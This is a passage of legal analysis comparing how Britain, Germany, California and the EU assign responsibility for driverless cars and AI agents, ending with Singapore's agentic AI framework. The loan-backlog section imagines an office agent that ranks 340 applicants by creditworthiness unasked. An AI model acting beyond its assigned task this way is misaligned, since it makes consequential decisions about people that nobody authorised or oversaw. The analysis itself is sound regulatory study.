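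Without rules that assign the driver's duties, the police may have nobody to hold responsible. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo taxi that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them. According to Claims Journal's *California Police Pulled Over A Waymo for An Illegal U-Turn* (2025), the officers wrote no ticket because their "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'". They reported a glitch to the company and hoped it would reprogram the car.

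### How Britain divides the job

To pass the self-driving test in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car must be able to travel autonomously, safely and legally. A car travels autonomously when its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or the road so that they can step in immediately. A system that needs someone to keep watching therefore fails the test, however rarely that person has to act.

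The government must write the safety standard as a statement of principles, which Parliament has to approve. The principles must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall. Careful and competent drivers are safer than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or texting. To count as driving legally, a car needs only an acceptably low risk of breaking a traffic rule. A car can meet the standard in only some places and conditions, so the government might authorise it only for motorways in dry weather.

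Every authorised car must have an authorised self-driving entity, whose name appears on a public register. In *Automated Vehicles Act*, the law firm Shoosmiths gives the example of an entity that is a manufacturer seeking approval to put the car on the market. The entity has general responsibility for ensuring that the car continues to pass the test. It must also be of good repute, financially sound and competent.

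A "user-in-charge" is a person who sits where they could take the wheel while the car drives itself. Under section 47 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, this person commits no offence arising from the way the car drives, so nobody can prosecute them if it runs a red light or fails to signal. The immunity can also cover the moments after they take back control. If the car drifts into a bus lane and then hands over control, the user-in-charge is still immune for the consequences, provided they drive from then on as a careful and competent driver would.

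For other purposes, the law treats the user-in-charge as the driver. The immunity doesn't cover the driver's condition or qualifications, so a drunk or unlicensed person can't rely on it. It also doesn't cover unpaid tolls, or a car that the user-in-charge chose to leave illegally parked. A person loses the immunity by tampering with the equipment so that the car drives itself outside its authorised conditions. The Act also makes it an offence to use an automated car in a dangerous state if the danger would have been obvious to a careful user when the self-driving feature took over. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if someone dies.

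This division matches what the person can know and do. Anyone can check for a loose bumper before setting off, but if the law lets someone stop watching the road, they can't also be responsible for noticing a red light.

Some cars will need to hand back control, which they do through a "transition demand". The government's requirements must ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that:

- anyone who might legally be the user-in-charge can perceive the demand, including people with disabilities;
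- they have enough time to prepare and take over, and the car keeps driving safely and legally in the meantime;
- the car gives another alert when the time runs out, and copes safely if nobody has taken over.

The immunity ends with the transition period. But if the user-in-charge has fallen asleep and the car fails to deal safely with their lack of response, they keep their immunity for what results from the car's failure. The Act makes giving a person time to act a design requirement. It doesn't set a number of seconds, and the time needed may well differ between a car crawling in traffic and one at motorway speed.

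To claim the immunity in court, the user-in-charge must prove that they held that role at the time and that the transition period hadn't ended. The best evidence will usually be the car's log, which the company that supplied the car is likely to hold. Section 14 lets the government require self-driving entities to collect data and share it with public authorities and private businesses such as insurers, so access to the log will depend largely on the regulations.

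As the law firm SHMA explains in *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, a car with nobody aboard in charge needs a licensed operator as well as a self-driving entity. The operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. Using a car with nobody in control and no licensed operator is an offence, and the maximum sentence is again life if someone dies. People who couldn't reasonably have known have a defence, which would cover most passengers.

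Shoosmiths calls the Act "light on detail" and expects many further regulations. The official online text marks some provisions as not yet in force. In June 2025 the government announced that small pilots of driverless taxis and buses would start in spring 2026 and that the full scheme would follow in the second half of 2027.

### The insurer pays first

Britain had already dealt with compensation in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer is directly liable to the people injured, including the person in the driver's seat. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else who is liable, such as a manufacturer that supplied defective software.

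Suppose the car knocks down a cyclist and breaks her leg. She must show that the car caused the accident, but she doesn't have to find out whether a camera, a map or a software update failed. The insurer pays her and then settles that question with the manufacturer. The insurer has engineers to consult and probably other claims about the same model to compare.

The rule has exceptions for people who helped cause the harm. The insurer can pay less to a cyclist who was partly at fault. It owes nothing to the person in charge of the car if the accident was wholly due to their negligence in letting the car drive itself when that wasn't appropriate. It can also limit its liability to a policyholder who made software changes that the policy forbids, or who failed to install an update that they knew or ought to have known was critical for safety.

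Paying first doesn't decide who was at fault. If the insurer can't prove that anyone else is liable, it bears the loss and presumably passes it on in premiums. The manufacturer then has less reason to fix the software. That seems an acceptable drawback if the cyclist gets paid, but only if a regulator is also watching the manufacturer.

### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless cars in approved operating areas. The law divides the driver's duties among the manufacturer, the holder and a technical supervisor. The holder, who is usually the owner, must maintain the car and make sure someone does the technical supervisor's work. The manufacturer must assess the car's risks, protect its electronics against attack and train the people who operate it.

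The technical supervisor must be a human being, whereas Britain's licensed operator can be a company. The supervisor can switch off the autonomous driving function and approve manoeuvres from a distance, but doesn't have to watch the car all the time. If the car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must first enter the statutory "minimal-risk condition", typically by stopping in a safe place with its hazard lights on. It then sends the supervisor a proposed manoeuvre and data about the scene. If a fallen tree blocks the lane, for example, the supervisor might let the car cross a solid white line to get round it. The car must not carry out a manoeuvre that would endanger people, even if the supervisor approves it.

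This arrangement gives the supervisor the knowledge, power and time that a duty to oversee requires, because the supervisor receives data describing the scene, can control the car from a distance, and takes over only once it has stopped. Few legal schemes have the machine wait for a human in this way, but the arrangement depends on the car detecting that it has a problem.

German law has long made a car's holder liable for injuries the car causes in operation, even if the holder did nothing wrong, and the 2021 amendments keep that rule for autonomous cars. An injured person can therefore claim compensation without showing that the technical supervisor made a mistake. The holder must also have liability insurance that covers the supervisor.

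### California's notices to the company

In California, the duty to obey traffic rules falls on the company whose technology drives the car. Under a 2024 statute, AB 1777, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. "Manufacturer" here means the maker of the autonomous technology, so a notice about a Waymo taxi goes to Waymo even though Jaguar built the car.

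The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses these companies, set out the procedure in *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), effective 1 July 2026. The officer leaves the notice in the car with the registration papers, and may first tell the car's remote operator about it. The company has 72 hours to pass the notice to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer saw a clear danger of injury and asked for a priority review. A company that misses the deadline can lose its permit.

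According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), each notice must confirm that the autonomous technology was engaged. The DMV can also ask for video and for data on the car's speed, braking and steering. Regulators have reason to want their own access to such records. In October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which dragged her twenty feet. The DMV withdrew Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging began.

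A notice carries no fine. The Teamsters, a union that represents many professional drivers, complained that enforcement is unequal because an officer can ticket a human driver for the same mistake. Jalopnik's *Police Can't Ticket Driverless Waymo For Illegal U-Turn* reports that Arizona and Texas let police cite robotaxis directly.

Small fines might not achieve much, however. San Francisco already gives Waymo parking tickets, which it can issue without a driver to cite. Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, reports 589 tickets in 2024, 4,178 in 2025, and almost as many in 2026 by mid-July. The fines since January 2025, which Waymo pays through a city programme for fleets, come to $957,008, or about $115 a ticket. The fleet grew over those years, so the figures don't show that each car parks worse than before, but they don't suggest that the fines have changed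 Waymo's parking much either.

Until April 2026, the DMV could formally sanction a company only by suspending or revoking its permit, and it did so sparingly. The new regulations also let the DMV reduce the number of cars, limit the hours or types of road, or require a person in the car. The company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data showing how it fixed the problem.

California has also added duties for emergencies. Companies must keep a telephone line on which emergency crews can reach a remote operator within thirty seconds, and must clear their cars from an area within two minutes of an official order. In October 2026 the state announced fines for companies whose cars block emergency crews for more than half an hour, as Moon (2026) reported in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*.

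### A driverless car enters a closed road

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a stretch of US Route 101 near Burlingame that was closed for construction (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Nobody was hurt. Around the same time, another Waymo in San Francisco appeared to try to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic.

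The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November and announced the decision six days later. A spokesperson told KQED, for its report *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, that the freeway service posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering active construction zones. Similar incidents on 18 May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures. Potter adds in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo had stopped its freeway rides in May and filed a federal recall report in June that described more than a dozen entries into closed freeway work zones. Waymo resumed the rides later in the year.

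It isn't publicly known whether an officer issued a notice for either November incident. The more effective of California's new powers has so far been the graduated restriction, which let the DMV stop freeway driving without shutting down the whole service. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in other states, where the DMV has no authority. Paoletto (2026) explains in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that to resume freeway rides in California, the company must prove its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions.

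The same event under the three systems, with nobody in the driver's seat, looks like this:

| Question | Britain, with the full scheme in force | Germany | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must see that the car can obey a closure? | The self-driving entity | Mainly the manufacturer | The company with the permit |
| Who deals with the car once it is inside? | The licensed operator | The technical supervisor | The company's remote operator; emergency officials may move the car |
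| What can the authorities do? | Change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation, even after one infraction | Withdraw the operating permit | Send the company a notice; restrict, suspend or revoke its permit |
| Who pays someone the car injures? | The insurer, which can then recover the money | The holder, through its insurer, without proof of fault | Whoever the injured person can show is liable |

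All three systems have trouble with a car that enters the closure without recognising it. A German car would not stop and propose a manoeuvre, so the technical supervisor would get no request. Similarly, a British car with someone at the wheel would not issue a transition demand. Britain's licensed operator has a broader duty to detect problems as well as respond to them. It might, for instance, compare its cars' positions with the highway authority's list of closures, but the government has yet to decide how much an operator must do.

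Waymo had more time to act than any remote operator, who would have had seconds to notice the cones. The company knew about the problem from May and could change the software or keep its cars off freeways. Three cars made the same mistake in the same place, presumably because they ran the same software. A ticket may change how one human driver behaves, but a fault shared by a fleet needs a remedy that covers every car.

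Waymo claims, Potter reports, that its cars have 82 percent fewer crashes involving injuries than human drivers. That is a good answer on overall safety. But even if the claim is right, the restriction may still be justified, because an average over millions of miles is weak evidence of the risk to a road crew inside a closure. Britain's test looks at particular places and circumstances, so it could also lead to a ban from motorways alone.

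The California order covers Waymo's permits for public service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Waymo can still test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, who then has the driver's duty to watch the road.

### The safety driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, employed by Uber to watch the road and take over if necessary. A television programme was streaming on her phone, and she looked up about a second before the impact.

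The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found in 2019 that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, and it failed to predict her path. Uber had arranged for the Volvo's own emergency braking to be off whenever Uber's software was driving. It had also programmed a one-second delay before hard braking, to avoid stopping for false alarms.

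The board named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risk poorly, supervising its operators badly, and having no way to deal with the complacency that sets in when people watch a machine that usually works. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew in each car from two people to one.

In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The company had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death. It ended its testing in Arizona and sold its self-driving division in 2020. That year a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

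In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compares people in Vasquez's position to the part of a car that crumples in a collision to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the nearest human can take the blame despite having had little control over how the system behaved, and this protects the technology and its makers. Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, who had to work from misleading instruments during the 1979 accident. She also discusses the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and left them to fly in conditions for which they had little practice. Porter and colleagues' "liability sink" is a similar idea, but it concerns who pays, while Elish's concerns blame more generally.

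The Tempe crash fits Elish's argument only in part. Vasquez had a working brake pedal, and the safety board thought that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. She was at fault in a way that the Air France pilots perhaps were not. But Uber had designed a job that people do badly, sitting for hours ready to correct a machine that hardly ever needs it. It had also removed the colleague who might have told her to put the phone away. Vasquez faced criminal charges, but Uber did not. Elish's argument is more convincing here as a complaint about how the law divided the blame than as a defence of Vasquez.

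Britain's Act would remove much of this problem for ordinary users, since a car that needs constant watching can't pass the self-driving test. But test drivers are still legally drivers, so the company has to protect them with shorter shifts, a second person or a camera that detects when the driver stops looking at the road.

### What a software agent lacks

Traffic law could reassign the driver's duties because it already had licences, number plates, insurance and a century of rules about what a driver must do. Most AI agents that work in software have none of these.

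Several companies build the parts of a self-driving taxi, but one company runs the fleet, updates the software and can call the cars back. In the invoice agent's case, the model developer, the agent product developer and the furniture maker each control something that the others can't change. A legislator could still name one of them as the responsible entity, as Britain does for cars. The agent product developer would be the natural candidate, since it decides what the product can do. Britain could also require companies to get authorisation before putting a car on the road, whereas a firm can connect an agent to its bank account in an afternoon.

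A police officer who sees a car in the wrong place can use its licence plate to find out who is responsible. The timber supplier sees only that a payment went to the wrong account, and may not know that an agent made it. Agent identifiers would be the nearest equivalent to a plate, but they are not compulsory.

Driving is also a defined task. A closed road is closed to everyone, and a regulator can test whether a car stays out. The furniture maker's agent may pay an invoice, write to a supplier and register a new payee in the same minute, and no equivalent of the highway code covers that combination. The standard "as safe as a careful and competent driver" has a fairly clear meaning because millions of people drive and the police record their crashes, but nobody keeps comparable records of accounts clerks' mistakes.

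A car in trouble can usually pull over, which gives the technical supervisor time to think. But a software agent that stops halfway through a batch of payments may leave some suppliers paid and others not, and stopping won't recover money already sent. The person supervising it may therefore need to intervene before it acts, and Singapore's framework has to account for how well people do that.

Finally, cars must be insured, and Britain's rule that the insurer pays first depends on this. No general law requires the furniture maker to insure its invoice agent, so the timber supplier would have to work out which company was at fault before any of them had to pay. Legislators could make firms insure their agents, but insurers would need to know what they were covering, and an agent's task can change with its next instruction.

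## AI agents under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, is a product-safety law, like the EU's rules on machinery. It assigns duties by role and fixes most of them in advance, based on the purpose a system had when its maker put it on the market. Finding the right category is fairly easy for a product that does one job, but with a general-purpose agent, a company may end up in a category it never chose.

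### Providers, deployers and private users

Under Article 3 of the EU AI Act, a provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 26*). Article 3 also defines a deployer as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority" (Taylor Wessing, *Obligations on deployers*).

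For the invoice agent, the model developer is the provider of a general-purpose model, the agent product developer is the provider of the system, and the furniture maker is the deployer. The purchasing manager acts for the furniture maker and has no separate role. *AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the model and the agent built on it are regulated separately.

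Most of the Act's duties concern high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a certain type of product, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an outside safety assessment. It is also high-risk if Annex III lists its intended purpose. The annex covers particular uses in eight areas, including recruitment, education, credit and policing. Paying suppliers is not on the list, and Nannini and colleagues classify an accounting agent as high-risk only if it assesses creditworthiness. The furniture maker's agent could empty the firm's bank account, yet the firm has few duties under the Act beyond helping its staff understand AI.

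If a system is high-risk, the Act divides the five oversight duties as follows:

| Duty | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Authorise and set limits | States the intended purpose and writes the instructions for use | Uses the system according to those instructions |
| Equip | Designs the system and has it assessed before sale | Checks that the input data it controls is relevant and representative |
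| Watch and stop | Builds in the means of oversight, or tells the deployer what to arrange | Assigns trained people, monitors the system and suspends it if a risk appears |
| Keep records | Builds in automatic logging and keeps the logs it controls | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Answer for harm | Faces penalties for breaching the Act; compensation comes from other laws | The same |

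Article 14 of the Act requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves oddly, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

Under Article 26, the deployer must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer has reason to think that the system is dangerous even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities. It must also inform people when a system listed in Annex III makes or helps make decisions about them. Banks can meet their duty to monitor the system by following the governance rules that financial law already imposes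 on them.

*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) describes logging as an interface between the companies, because logs help the deployer supervise the system and show those further up the chain how it behaves. But each company is only required to keep the logs it controls. If the agent runs on the product developer's servers, the deployer may have little more than a list of finished tasks.

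A person who uses an agent privately has none of the deployer's duties. The definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity, and Article 2(10), included in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), repeats the exception. The exception makes sense because few households could train an overseer or keep six months of logs, and the provider still has its own duties.

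The exception for personal activities leaves a gap in protection for third parties. Suppose two parents ask an agent to pick five of forty nanny applicants to interview. The Act lists recruitment as high-risk, but hiring a nanny is presumably a personal activity. If so, the parents are not deployers and don't have to assign an overseer or tell the other thirty-five applicants that software turned them down.

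### The new dates

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council postponed them in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation dated 8 July. It entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. For the uses listed in Annex III, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

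The legislators acted because the technical standards that tell providers how to comply were late, as were the national bodies that will supervise the assessments. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the standards matter to providers because a company that follows them will be presumed to comply with the Act.

Some of the Act's rules already apply to agents. Its transparency duties have covered systems that interact with people or generate content since 2 August 2026, and the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain them. A timber supplier may learn through these duties that it is corresponding with software, but they don't require anyone to watch what the software does.

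### Do the definitions cover agents?

The Act doesn't mention agents as a category. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Commission says the Act doesn't need to, because the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are "sufficient to cover AI agents". The rules for both therefore apply. For example, an agent must not manipulate people in harmful ways, and one with a high-risk purpose will have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. A model's autonomy and use of tools can also count towards its designation as a model with systemic risk, which gives its developer further duties.

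The Commission adds that its regulatory considerations are "only preliminary at this stage", because agents are developing quickly. Nannini and colleagues quoted this caveat in April 2026. It remained after the Commission updated the page with the postponed dates. Nannini and colleagues also found that the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises the Act, had published no guidance specifically about agents by early 2026.

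The Commission is surely right that the Act's definitions cover agents. The Act defines an AI system as one that works with varying levels of autonomy, may adapt after deployment and can influence physical or virtual environments, which describes an agent well. The Act therefore applies, but the definitions don't settle which company is responsible when an agent starts doing something that nobody sold it for.

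### How a customer becomes the provider

*Article 25* deals with changes of role. A deployer, distributor, importer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A contract can allocate the duties differently.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
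- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or the purpose for which it was assessed. A company that makes such a change must have the system assessed again.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. Since the Omnibus, Article 25 has specified that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The original provider does not have to help if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

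The provider of a high-risk system must also have written agreements with third parties that supply models, tools, services, components or processes for the system. Each agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements.

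Such agreements suit a planned supply chain, where a company can sign them in advance with suppliers such as its model developer and cloud host. They are impractical when the company's agent finds a supplier, such as a credit-reference website, in the middle of a task, and even more so when the task is delegated across several companies.

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, shows how the third route to becoming a provider works for general-purpose systems. The paper is part of a series from the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a research body, and was supported by its members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. In his simplest example, a company uses a general-purpose chat system to build a tool that ranks job applicants from their CVs. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it chose a high-risk purpose, even though it hasn't altered the underlying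 software.

His next example is less clear. A company licenses the same system as an assistant for all its employees, and some personnel staff use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates' qualifications. If this use changes the system's intended purpose, many ordinary customers will become providers without noticing. If it doesn't, the software may influence hiring without anyone having assessed it for that use.

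### A backlog of loan applications

An agent can take the same step without an employee asking for it. Suppose that in January 2028 a regional savings bank uses a general office agent for its emails, documents and spreadsheets. A team leader tells it to clear a backlog of 340 applications for home-renovation loans by Friday. The agent sorts the files and writes to applicants who forgot their payslips. Then it uses incomes and past arrears to estimate who is most likely to repay, and puts those people at the top of the list. Loan officers start at the top, and by Friday they have lent all the money set aside for the month.

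Ranking people by creditworthiness is a high-risk use. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026), a credit score can be a ranking as well as a number. The score must concern natural persons and their access to an essential service, which includes most loans but not, for instance, a loan for a holiday. The use is high-risk even though the loan officers take the final decision, because the Commission holds that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose. The exemption for preparatory tasks does not cover systems that profile people, as this ranking does. If the agent had only checked for missing payslips or forged documents, it would probably not have been classified as high-risk.

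The Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, which is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. What the agent does on one occasion doesn't determine its classification by itself. To identify the provider, we have to check whether anyone has changed the intended purpose.

The agent can't have changed the system's purpose in the legal sense, since Article 25 applies to persons and organizations. The team leader wanted an empty inbox and never mentioned ranking. The bank is a better candidate because it connected the agent to the loan files, but it had no plan to introduce credit scoring. Schnurr concludes that the rule on changed purposes is not well suited to a system whose purpose emerges from its own behaviour. He asks for guidance on how to divide responsibility between the agent's provider and the organization whose environment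 it acts in.

The draft guidelines offer a way around this problem. Under the European Commission's general principles, a provider that presents its product as useful for nearly everything, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, has in effect intended those uses too, especially if they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertisements show a bank clerk giving loan files to the agent. On this view, nobody at the bank changed the agent's intended use, because the agent was already high-risk when it went on sale.

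So the answer depends heavily on what the product developer wrote before the bank bought the agent:

| What happened | Who is the provider? | Who must build in the means of oversight? | Who must assign the overseer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer sold the agent for office work of every kind | The product developer | The product developer | The bank |
| The developer clearly excluded credit scoring, and the bank changed the purpose | The bank | The bank | The bank |
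| The developer clearly excluded credit scoring, and nobody changed the purpose | The product developer, but of a system that is not high-risk | Nobody, under Article 14 | Nobody, under Article 26 |

The second outcome is awkward for the bank because, as provider, it needed an assessment before putting the system into service, but it didn't know that it had a high-risk system until the agent had finished. It also has to ensure that a loan officer can understand and override the ranking, inside a product that another company wrote. The developer excluded credit scoring, which helped to make the bank the provider and also releases the developer from its duty to help. Schnurr points out that the duty to make written agreements with suppliers has no such exception, so the developer might still owe some help as a supplier, though the Act leaves that unclear.

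The third outcome is worse for the applicants because the Act would then give them no overseer. Data protection and banking law would still apply, but neither would make anyone the provider of a credit-scoring system.

A regulator could sensibly borrow the ratification rule from agency law and treat the bank as having changed the purpose once its managers knew about the ranking and let the loan officers keep using it. The AI Act contains no such rule. Such a rule would not help the people the bank turned down in the first week, but it would at least tie the provider's duties to a decision that somebody made. In May the Commission was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could adopt such a test.

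Regardless of who has to assign the overseer, the overseer would have had enough time to act, because the agent ranked the applicants within minutes and the bank didn't lend the money until Friday. A loan officer could also have ignored the list and read the files by date. But the bank's staff didn't know how the agent had sorted the applicants, because the list didn't show it. A notice saying that the agent had ordered them by likely repayment would have helped more than a stop button, provided that somebody at the bank recognised what it meant. How often people in that position do recognise it is an empirical question, which Singapore's framework has to address.

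### Behaviour that changes after the assessment

The bank could avoid the argument about purpose by buying an agent that its provider has assessed for credit scoring. But it would then face what Nannini and colleagues call runtime behavioural drift. An agent can keep a memory of earlier tasks and adjust its plans in response to the results. Suppose loan officers tend to reject applicants with seasonal jobs, and the agent begins to rank such applicants lower as a result. After six months, it treats applicants differently from how it did when it passed the assessment, even though nobody has edited the software.

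If the provider worked out in advance how a system might change as it learns, and included this in the original assessment, the Act does not treat the change as a substantial modification. A change beyond what was assessed may count as one, so the provider has to be able to tell which kind has occurred. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behavior drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements.

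I think this conclusion rules out only drift that leaves no trace, not every agent that learns. A provider can save the agent's memory at intervals, repeat the original tests and compare the results. Nannini and colleagues want providers to begin with an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. This is good advice for an agent with a dozen fixed tools. But the inventory will never be complete for an agent that can browse the web and write its own programs, so the provider may have to restrict what the agent can do.

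Duties are even harder to assign when several companies supply the AI systems. Schnurr describes a hospital with systems from four vendors. One estimates how risky an operation will be for each patient. A second uses that estimate to advise on anaesthetic, and a third uses it to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward after the operation. The third system's warnings also help the hospital allocate beds.

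The vendor of System A then recalibrates it on data from newer patients. The update makes it more accurate for elderly people and stays within the plan the vendor declared beforehand, so it probably isn't a substantial modification. But the ward alarm was tested with the old scores and may now miss a patient who is getting worse. The alarm's vendor hasn't changed it, and both companies can truthfully say they followed the rules.

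The Commission's draft would assess linked systems as a whole if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, and would treat agents that work through linked actions the same way. This would stop a company from splitting a credit-scoring system into three harmless-looking parts. It doesn't fully answer Schnurr's question, however, because the linked actions must together serve an "intended high-risk purpose". The hospital chose to connect its four systems, but an agent may choose its own connections, which again makes it unclear whose intention counts.

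Schnurr suggests a periodic check on whether many small updates have together amounted to a substantial modification. The same check could catch gradual drift in an agent's behaviour. He acknowledges that it would add to the cost of compliance. That cost would presumably recur even in years when nothing had changed.

### The case for purpose and contracts

Not everyone thinks that agents need special treatment. Horion told the law firm Pinsent Masons that the draft guidelines combine "flexibility with accountability", and welcomed the rule on linked components as a helpful signal for agentic systems. Companies have to judge how to classify their systems and be able to show how they reached that judgment.

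Teichmann gives a more general defence of a division much like BSA's, though he writes about general-purpose models rather than agents specifically. He argues that duties should follow control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. Information and restrictions pass down the chain through instructions and contracts, and a company in the middle has to pass them on and add its own.

In the loan example, this is a fair challenge to the claim that nobody chose the high-risk use. The product developer chose to sell an agent that could read any document and draw conclusions from it, and the bank chose to give it the applicants' income records. Anyone who tells a capable assistant to clear a backlog of loan applications can expect it to sort them somehow, and creditworthiness is an obvious basis. Waiting for the law to define an emergent purpose may only give both companies an excuse not to ask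 beforehand what the agent is likely to do.

Contracts are a weaker safeguard for the applicants, who are not parties to them. A small bank will usually have to accept the developer's standard terms, and a written restriction doesn't by itself stop the agent. Like Desai and Riedl, Nannini and colleagues favour technical limits, which they would enforce outside the language model. The bank could let the agent see which documents are missing from each file, but not the figures in the file. That would enforce the contract's restriction and greatly shorten the inventory of possible actions.

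I find the defence convincing for uses that a careful company could foresee, which probably include this one. I find it less convincing for uses that become apparent only after months of operation, or when several companies' products interact. Somebody has to keep monitoring for those uses after the system is sold, and the Act clearly assigns that duty only once it has classified the system as high-risk.

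### Who pays after 9 December 2026

The EU provides for compensation in its revised Product Liability Directive, not in the AI Act. The directive was adopted in 2024 and replaces one from 1985. Nannini and colleagues list it among the laws that agent providers must follow alongside the Act. Member states must write it into their national law, and it covers products that reach the market or go into service after 9 December 2026.

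The main change for agents is that software now expressly counts as a product, including AI software that runs on someone else's servers. The exception is free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

The manufacturer is liable under the directive, and for an agent that would normally be the agent product developer. If a defective component, such as the underlying model, caused the harm, its manufacturer can be liable too, and the injured person can claim the whole amount from either. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, also counts as a manufacturer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can claim against the importer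 or the manufacturer's representative in the EU. A deployer that only uses the agent is not liable under the directive, although it may be under national law. None of these companies can exclude its liability to the injured person by contract.

The directive also deals with two problems that agents make worse. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that the defect appeared later if it came from software or updates still under the manufacturer's control.

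Claimants get some help with evidence, which would have been useful to the job applicants suing Workday. Once claimants present a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. This is close to what Cheong and colleagues proposed for AI agents.

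The directive has severe limits, however. Only natural persons can claim compensation for their own losses. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes. It excludes pure economic loss, which is financial loss without injury or property damage. It also excludes discrimination and breaches of privacy unless they lead to harm that it covers.

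A family whose household agent erases ten years of photographs may therefore have a claim against the agent's manufacturer. The timber supplier has no such claim, because it is a company and has lost only money. Even if the supplier were a self-employed carpenter, the missing €4,180 would be pure economic loss. The rejected loan applicants are natural persons, but being refused a loan isn't an injury, and unfair treatment alone isn't enough for a claim. They would first have to find out that an agent had ranked them, and then rely on discrimination, data protection or national liability law.

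## Singapore's framework and the supervision of agents inside a company

A company that deploys an agent has to divide the supervision among its staff. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to make oversight possible, but the Act mostly leaves the deployer to organise it. Singapore's government has published much more detailed advice. In January 2026 the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the country's digital industries, released a framework for companies that deploy agents. Version 1.5 followed in May, after more than sixty companies had commented on the first version.

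### Four dimensions, all voluntary

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) covers agents that a company buys as well as those it builds. The recommendations fall under four headings, which IMDA calls dimensions:

- Assess and bound the risks upfront. The company decides whether the task suits an agent at all, then limits the tools and data the agent can reach.
- Make humans meaningfully accountable. The company settles who is responsible for what, and which actions need a person's approval.
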